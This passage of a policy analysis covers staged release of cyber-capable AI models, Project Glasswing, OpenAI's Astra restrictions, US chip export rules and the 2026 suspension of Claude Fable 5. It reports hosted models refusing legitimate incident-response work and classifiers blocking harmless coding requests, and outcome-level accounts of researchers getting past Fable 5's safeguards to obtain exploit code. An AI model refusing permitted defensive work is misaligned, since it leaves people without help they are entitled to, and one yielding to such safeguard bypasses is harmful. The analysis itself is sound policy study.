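Commey compares all four policies using a fuller model in which a large gap between attackers and defenders causes disproportionate harm. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. He advises against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread across ranges he chose. The inputs included how fast each group finds substitutes, how much opportunistic misuse occurs and how well safeguards deter it.

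| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6% of the combinations he examined, but nobody knows how likely each combination is. The shares also depend heavily on his ranges. Controlled access did best in only 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

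The scan is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. So people who focus on whether foreign states will catch up may neglect the more important question of how many unskilled people would misuse a model that anyone could download.

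Commey kept the discount rate at 0.35 throughout and always ranked the policies' ordinary benefits in the same order, with the most open policy first. He calls this ranking his most consequential structural assumption. Several of the inputs he did vary have never been measured, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

### Liability as an incentive to use the time

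Commey takes the defenders' speed as given, but defenders can choose how hard to work. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. Early access gives the bank time to repair flaws before an attack can begin, and liability for the harm gives it a reason to use that time.

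Making the bank fully liable isn't always best. With more liability, the bank spends more on defense, but an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear also hurries, so the extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. This problem shrinks as the window lengthens, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker is still excluded. With a long enough window, full liability is optimal. But a long window also makes everyone else wait, so a shorter window with partial liability can be better overall.

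Depending on the costs, it may be best to withhold the model, stage access to it or release it immediately. Gans finds that if AI gets better at finding flaws for both attackers and defenders, staged access is best in more cases, but the best window for it isn't necessarily longer. He derives these results for a bank whose initial exposure is small, so they may not hold for an organization with thousands of old, unrepaired flaws.

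*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also models strategic responses, but the lab moves first by committing to a release policy, and then a defender and an adversary respond to each other. In Commey's model, by contrast, neither side speeds up in response to the other.

### Limited release as a test

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason for limited release, which is to learn how dangerous a system is. Their model has two periods. In the first, a developer can release a system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it uses what it has learned to release the system widely or withdraw it. If the expected harm is low enough, immediate release is best. If it is higher, the ideal number of testers is:

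testers = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population, and κ is the number of testers that would reveal the risk with certainty. α, which is below 1, determines how quickly smaller tests become informative. Λ is the expected future value of the information divided by the expected net harm from giving one more person the system now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N is 1 million, κ is 100,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1. The ideal test has 25,000 users and a 50% chance of revealing the risk. If the developer instead believes Λ is 0.15, it will want 56,250 users, more than twice as many.

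Guerreiro and colleagues expect that, for some levels of risk, developers will release a system to everyone when a test would be better for society. A developer bears little of the harm that its system does to other people, and it may also underestimate that harm. Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't fully solve this, since a developer that underestimates the harm also underestimates what it will have to pay. The researchers propose that a regulator decide whether a system needs a test, and then use the results to approve or prohibit wider release.

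A test is useful only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. Otherwise the information comes too late, Λ falls to zero, and the formula gives zero testers. A lab can therefore run such a test with a hosted model but not with published weights.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of such a test, but it fits their economic model only partly. Anthropic presented the project mainly as an attempt to use its AI model's hacking ability for defense before others acquired that ability. Also, a test with carefully chosen companies can show how well an AI model finds flaws, but not how criminals would misuse it.

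### Whom Project Glasswing admitted

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. AISI recorded a jump in the model's hacking ability that same month. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organizations got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

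On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, which first had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many launch partners had used the model for several weeks before the April announcement, which gave them a head start of roughly three months over this second group. Anthropic set no date for public access. It had said in a May 22 update that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

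According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), firms under Chinese or Russian control could not get access to Mythos Preview at any point, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software did not get access either, and the public models they could use were much weaker. On a test of writing working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

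### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model helped it find in a previous version.

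Repairs were slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by May 22, and that they had patched 75 of them. It said patches took two weeks on average, but that figure may cover only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, in which case it understates how long the rest will take. Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure period and thought it had missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. It also said some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

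Mosk provides independent evidence from public records of software flaws. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the model wasn't finding only trivial flaws.

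The effect is less clear when the Glasswing firms are compared with more similar companies. Their disclosures rose by about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. It therefore covers only two months after the launch, and disclosures kept rising afterwards, so the smaller estimate may understate the eventual effect. But the larger estimate, from the comparison with Chinese firms, could partly reflect differences in size, disclosure rules and the AI tools the firms can use.

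Mythos probably caused only part of the increase. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 staff-discovered flaws a month to 32, which is strong evidence that access helped. But those discoveries account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled over the same period, mostly from people with no credited discoveries in 2024, and independent researchers had no access to Mythos.

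Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported. But his data covered only flaws that had been fixed and made public, so they would miss a backlog of undisclosed ones. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than he would otherwise have expected. At that rate they would need 21 months to disclose 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners, but it suggests that many serious flaws remained secret and possibly unrepaired. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches. In Commey's model, a defender has finished only when the protection is in place, so counts of discovered flaws overstate the window's success.

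### Did the head start stop attacks?

Mosk found no evidence that the increase in disclosures helped attackers by telling them where to look. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms.

The share fell by two thirds because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' flaws each month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The data are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, although Mosk considers a doubling unlikely.

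The benefit could still appear later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used between April and September, so repairs made that summer could reduce attacks only after those exploits stopped working. If Glasswing's partners removed flaws that attackers would have found in 2027, that benefit can't appear in data from 2026.

### What the excluded groups lost

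Some companies pay independent researchers to report flaws in their software, and Project Glasswing gave some of those companies a much better way to search their own code. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than a researcher with no such specialization. But the specialized researcher reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software, and was no less likely to remain active.

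Excluding these researchers may therefore have had a useful side effect, since they moved to software that the model's users weren't searching. Mosk cautions that part of this shift could continue an earlier trend. The shift was also small for most people. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' software, it meant finding about one fewer flaw in that software every two years. Mosk did not measure what happened to their earnings.

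The excluded Chinese firms disclosed no fewer flaws than before, but they and their customers lost the chance to find more. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products were in routers and cameras, which criminals can hijack and combine into large networks to attack people in any country. Leaving these products less secure could therefore also harm people outside China.

Other companies initially lacked information as well as access. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the original agreements required confidentiality and Anthropic relaxed them about a month after the launch. Sharing helps firms that use the same software as a Glasswing partner, but it does much less for a firm whose own code nobody has examined with the model.

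### OpenAI's staged release of Astra

OpenAI restricted particular capabilities instead of a whole model. Its *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, part of its program for defenders.

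According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI made wider access depend on how the model performed among the testers and gave no fixed date. This resembles the test that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, except that the developer both runs the test and judges the result.

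Restricting only some capabilities lets most firms use the new model for ordinary work, so it should reduce output less than withholding the model. But it relies on safeguards to separate permitted requests from prohibited ones. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other checks may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. Outsiders had no accounts for Mythos Preview, so they could not send it such requests.

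The safeguards can also obstruct defenders. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Commey recounts that when Hugging Face was attacked in July, the company's responders wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The hosted frontier models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code, so the team finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey suggests that providers set up an emergency mode for identified responders, or that critical organizations keep their own vetted model in reserve.

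OpenAI had begun to address this problem before it announced the Astra restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on August 10 that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the model can find unknown flaws and combine several into an attack. Defenders who couldn't yet use Astra for such work could apply for this specialized version of the previous model.

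Approval is of limited use to an organization that can't afford the service. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months, and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply. In Commey's model, a head start is more valuable when it reaches more defenders, but only if they can deploy fixes for the flaws they find. A volunteer who already has more reports than she can handle may need help writing patches more than another way to find flaws.

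OpenAI also has a commercial reason to control who gets these capabilities. Fortune reports that the company considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue. Commey points out that a lab can profit from restricting a model even if the restriction gives defenders no useful head start, and may then restrict it more than is best for society. A lab can also release too much if openness helps it win customers while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

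## Chip exports: the US diffusion rule and its repeal

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, before it tried to limit access to AI models. Chips are easier to control because each one has to come from one of a few factories and can be in only one place at a time, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Developers also need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so an official who knows where the chips went can roughly estimate who could build such a model.

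A limit on chips is still a crude tool. The processors that train a model to find software flaws can also run a bank's customer service, so the limit slows adoption along with proliferation. It also does little to restrict work that needs few chips, such as the small experiments behind many new training methods. In its final days, the Biden administration tried a more selective approach, offering foreign buyers more chips if they accepted more monitoring.

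### How the diffusion rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sorts the countries into three tiers:

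- Tier 1: the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy without a cap.
- Tier 2: all remaining countries, from Poland and Israel to India and Brazil. Most purchases counted toward a cap.
- Tier 3: Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a licence.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The table uses that rate to convert the rule's limits (BIS, 2025) into numbers of chips.

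| Route | Who could use it | Limit in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Allied exception | Companies based and located in tier 1 | None |
| Low-volume exception | Any buyer outside tier 3 | About 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in tier 2 | About 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 |
| National validated end user | A vetted company, in one approved country | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
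| Universal validated end user | A vetted company from tier 1, in most countries | A quarter of its AI computing power outside tier 1, and 7% in any one country there |

A tier 2 government could double its country's cap by giving security assurances to the United States. But chips held by national validated end users did not count toward the cap. By 2027, one such company could have installed more than six times as many chips in a country as that country's ordinary licences allowed in total.

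In return, a validated company had to accept close monitoring. It had to report twice a year how many chips it held and where, keep records for five years and admit US inspectors. National validated end users also had to list their customers and show that they had a way to prove their chips hadn't left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. An accredited outside assessor would check cybersecurity every year. Server rooms couldn't have windows, and sites needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

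The rule did not restrict most ordinary use of AI. A validated company needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in tier 2 countries, but it could rent out chips there for running models or sell access to hosted models. A Brazilian retailer could therefore have used a US frontier model as before. The rule mainly limited who could own large amounts of computing power and where, which matters more for building a model than for adopting one.

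BIS also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sending them abroad required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if the recipient's headquarters were outside tier 1. An exception let tier 1 companies store weights in tier 2 if the building met the security standards.

This control did not apply to published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. This exemption fits the idea of marginal risk, but under the rule a developer could have needed a licence to store a model in a guarded building in Poland, even though it could publish the same model's weights without one.

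### The costs and benefits BIS claimed

BIS argued that more capable models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could also support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It cited a 2024 threat assessment by the Director of National Intelligence and a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report. These official judgments concern what AI might make possible and don't quantify the harm per actor.

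BIS said models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions" would bring benefits in health care, education, food and climate change. It postponed compliance until May 15, 2025, to give companies time to prepare and comment. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), said the policy would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while sharing the benefits with partner countries.

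Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided" the same day, arguing that bureaucracy would waste America's technological lead and that the rules would do nothing for US security. Nvidia would have lost sales under the caps, so its opposition is weak evidence about security, but it may still be right about the bureaucracy.

EU officials objected too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Tier 1 included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. A data center in Germany would have faced no cap, while the same project in Poland would have counted against a national allowance.

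### The repeal

The Trump administration announced the repeal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS gave no estimate of the lost innovation or sales.

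BIS still acknowledged the danger of proliferation. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of it, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. On the same day, BIS published three guidance documents warning companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, about letting US chips train or run Chinese models, and about the tricks smugglers use to divert shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025), exporters have more checking to do but more freedom to work with countries that the old rule would have limited.

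The best argument for keeping the rule is that exporters can't do this checking well. A seller sees one order, but a smuggler can spread purchases over many sellers and countries. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have counted licensed chips by country and received regular inventories from the largest foreign data centers. After the repeal, BIS depended more on what each seller noticed. But the rule would also have imposed paperwork on thousands of harmless buyers, and it could not have stopped a determined buyer from lying.

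BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can settle the argument by looking at its results. The agency promised a replacement in May 2025 but took 18 months to issue one.

### Export promotion and the Gulf agreements

The administration then made exports a goal in themselves. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, models, security measures and applications to foreign buyers. The growth claim was that US firms would win market share and revenue from Chinese firms if other countries built on American technology. The order still required the packages to comply with export controls, so the program didn't replace licensing.

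The largest agreements were in the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. The UAE committed to align its security rules more closely with American ones and prevent diversion of US technology. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

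A GB300 has more than twice the processing performance of an H100, so each approval alone exceeded the diffusion rule's ordinary cap for a whole country. But the rule would also have let a Gulf company install far more if it became a validated end user. Both administrations traded chips for monitoring, but Biden's officials published the terms in advance for every country, while Trump's negotiated them one deal at a time. Negotiated terms can be fitted to the buyer, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the monitoring is as strict as the published standard would have been.

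The November 2026 replacement kept some control over chip exports to the region. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in deals that involve only certain preapproved entities.

### H200 sales to China

US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to meet US limits, and three months later it reversed the decision (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

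BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would now judge each application for such exports separately instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes Kessler's growth claim that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers.

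The argument about diffusion was that conditions on the exports would contain the risk. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them. The Federal Register text also required sellers to show that exports would not take factory capacity from US customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers for use in the United States.

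That limit protects American supply better than it prevents proliferation. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, ten times the diffusion rule's ordinary cap for a friendly country such as Poland. The main monitoring condition was also weak because it had the Chinese buyer screen its own remote users. The United States was relying on the buyer to report customers it might prefer to keep.

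The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that, under these terms, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by May 11, 2026, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, although the Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

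Press reports raise doubts about the vetting. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found an empty building at its address, and company records linked its owners to an investment firm under US restrictions. One case can't show how often the review fails, but the *Times* reported dozens of approvals it considered questionable.

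Few of the approved chips had reached China by the summer. On July 14, 2026, Kessler told a House committee that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed H200-generation chips in China for the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, it announced that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why. Reuters had reported that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese processors, had withheld permission for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

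These figures are hard to reconcile. If all $2.4 billion had paid for those 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. Some may have been sold outside that quarter or not yet counted as sales, or the estimate of the stock may be too high. In any case, the chips stayed off the mainland mainly because of Beijing, so the low volume is not evidence that the American conditions worked.

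### Smuggling and rented computing power

Chinese companies can also get advanced chips illegally. In 2025, researchers at CNAS, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled sales. The legal approvals of early 2026 covered about six times the median estimate, but most of the approved chips didn't arrive, whereas most of the smuggled ones presumably did.

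Renting was simpler because a Chinese company could use chips in a Malaysian data center without importing anything. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, drew particular suspicion because Chinese firms use its chips remotely. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several agencies wanted to add it to a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026. These are allegations, and none includes an estimate of how many chips were involved.

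BIS addressed renting in its long-promised replacement rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule formally ended the diffusion rule and its control on model weights. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also covers data centers that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. An operator that later starts serving such customers needs permission for the chips it already has.

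Data centers now do the monitoring and must check who owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data center refuses to share the results, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. This gives sellers a reason to ask for the results. But a Chinese company could still hide behind owners with no visible link to it, and the New Matrix case suggests some may already do so.

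The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. All five countries would have been in tier 2 of the diffusion rule, hence the title of The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule is narrower because it has no national caps and adds only five countries to the about 40 that already needed licences. Most of the world can still buy freely unless the chips will serve restricted customers.

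The remote access rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. Bessent said afterwards that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and China promised unspecified countermeasures.

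### Lost sales and lost time

How much revenue a chipmaker loses to export controls depends on whether it can find other buyers. When the US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and supplier orders it couldn't use, and reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so the chips had few other customers.

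The estimates for the November 2026 rule are larger and less certain. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because customers were already waiting for its newest chips. Both could be right about demand. If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, it can sell the chips it would have sold in Malaysia to buyers in Texas instead. The cost to Nvidia is then small, but Malaysian firms may still have to wait for computing power they would have used productively, and neither estimate includes that loss.

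The effect on Chinese AI is even harder to measure. IFP estimates that 16 times as much compute gives US labs a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months, so H200 sales large enough to double Chinese labs' compute would bring them about three months closer to the frontier. But many of the approved chips would have gone to other work. The approved buyers include the carmaker BYD, and Tencent has a huge number of users to serve.

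Huang argued for selling chips to China because, he said, export controls hand the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. But Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it intends to give them much of that market anyway, so American sales may hold them back less than he claimed.

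## Government limits on access to frontier models

In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on two AI models already in use. Export controls on chips limit what foreign developers can build later, but this order cut off customers' access to finished models within hours. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Both models were hosted, so Anthropic could already monitor their use.

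### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders.

A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give federal agencies a new model up to 30 days before its release. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had kept a licensing system out of the order because he feared it would lead to regulatory capture by the biggest labs.

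Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States.

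Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The official who spoke to Axios, however, said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

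Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the clearest statement about proliferation when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not estimate the probability or cost of those risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

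### Why everyone lost access

The order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. For example, the order barred a French engineer working in Texas from using Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't tell her account from an American colleague's. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

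Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough, because many people use a model through another company's product. Mondaq points out that the restriction could also cover internal tools and agents that automatically pass requests to a controlled model. An American bank with its own Fable-based assistant would have had to know the citizenship of every employee and contractor who used it.

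The legal basis was also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review questions whether a provider has "exported" anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt, since the user receives text, not the weights. BIS had earlier treated even rented computing power as outside its export rules.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, frontier developers would have to stop releasing models. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress raised a similar worry about the precedent for other developers, users and investors.

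### How access returned

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| June 26 | Still suspended | Allowed for more than 100 US institutions |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| July 1 | Available again worldwide | Available again to approved US organizations |

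The June 26 permission covered organizations on a list attached to a second letter from Lutnick. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), these organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Everyone else still needed one. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Anthropic described the recipients as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

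Lutnick made the restriction workable by approving organizations instead of individuals, because Anthropic could check whether an account belonged to a listed company without learning each employee's nationality. But the terms that Axios and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quoted cover who may use Mythos 5, not which tasks they may use it for or what records they must keep.

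Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but gave no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to provide computing power for government research.

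The commitments give officials more information about future models, and officials didn't have to keep customers offline to get it. However, Anthropic made the commitments under threat of a renewed ban, and a purely voluntary process might not have secured as much.

Fable 5 also returned with a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic, in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon found, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, so after July 1 customers still could not use Fable 5 for some harmless requests.

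### What the suspension cost and prevented

Neither Anthropic nor Lutnick gave a figure for customers' losses in their announcements. Keeping US firms one model-year behind would cost about $60 billion a year, by the earlier calculation, so nineteen days would cost roughly $3.1 billion. But Fable 5 made up only 6% of businesses' Anthropic tokens in Ramp's data. If it would have done 6% of all the work firms give to AI, the loss would be about $190 million. Even that may be too high, since many firms use other developers' models.

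Customers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. Mondaq notes that companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model might still have had interruptions. Spencer Fane found that, under many contracts, an 18-day suspension was too long for the small credits that providers give after an outage, but too short to let a customer terminate.

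The uncertainty may have done more harm than the days without access, since any firm building on a US frontier model now has to plan for another sudden ban. The evidence that the June order drove firms to Chinese models is weak, because firms were already switching to save money.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the exploit code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the order did not affect. If these results are right, the reported technique added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

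Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others also doubted the danger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic also says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

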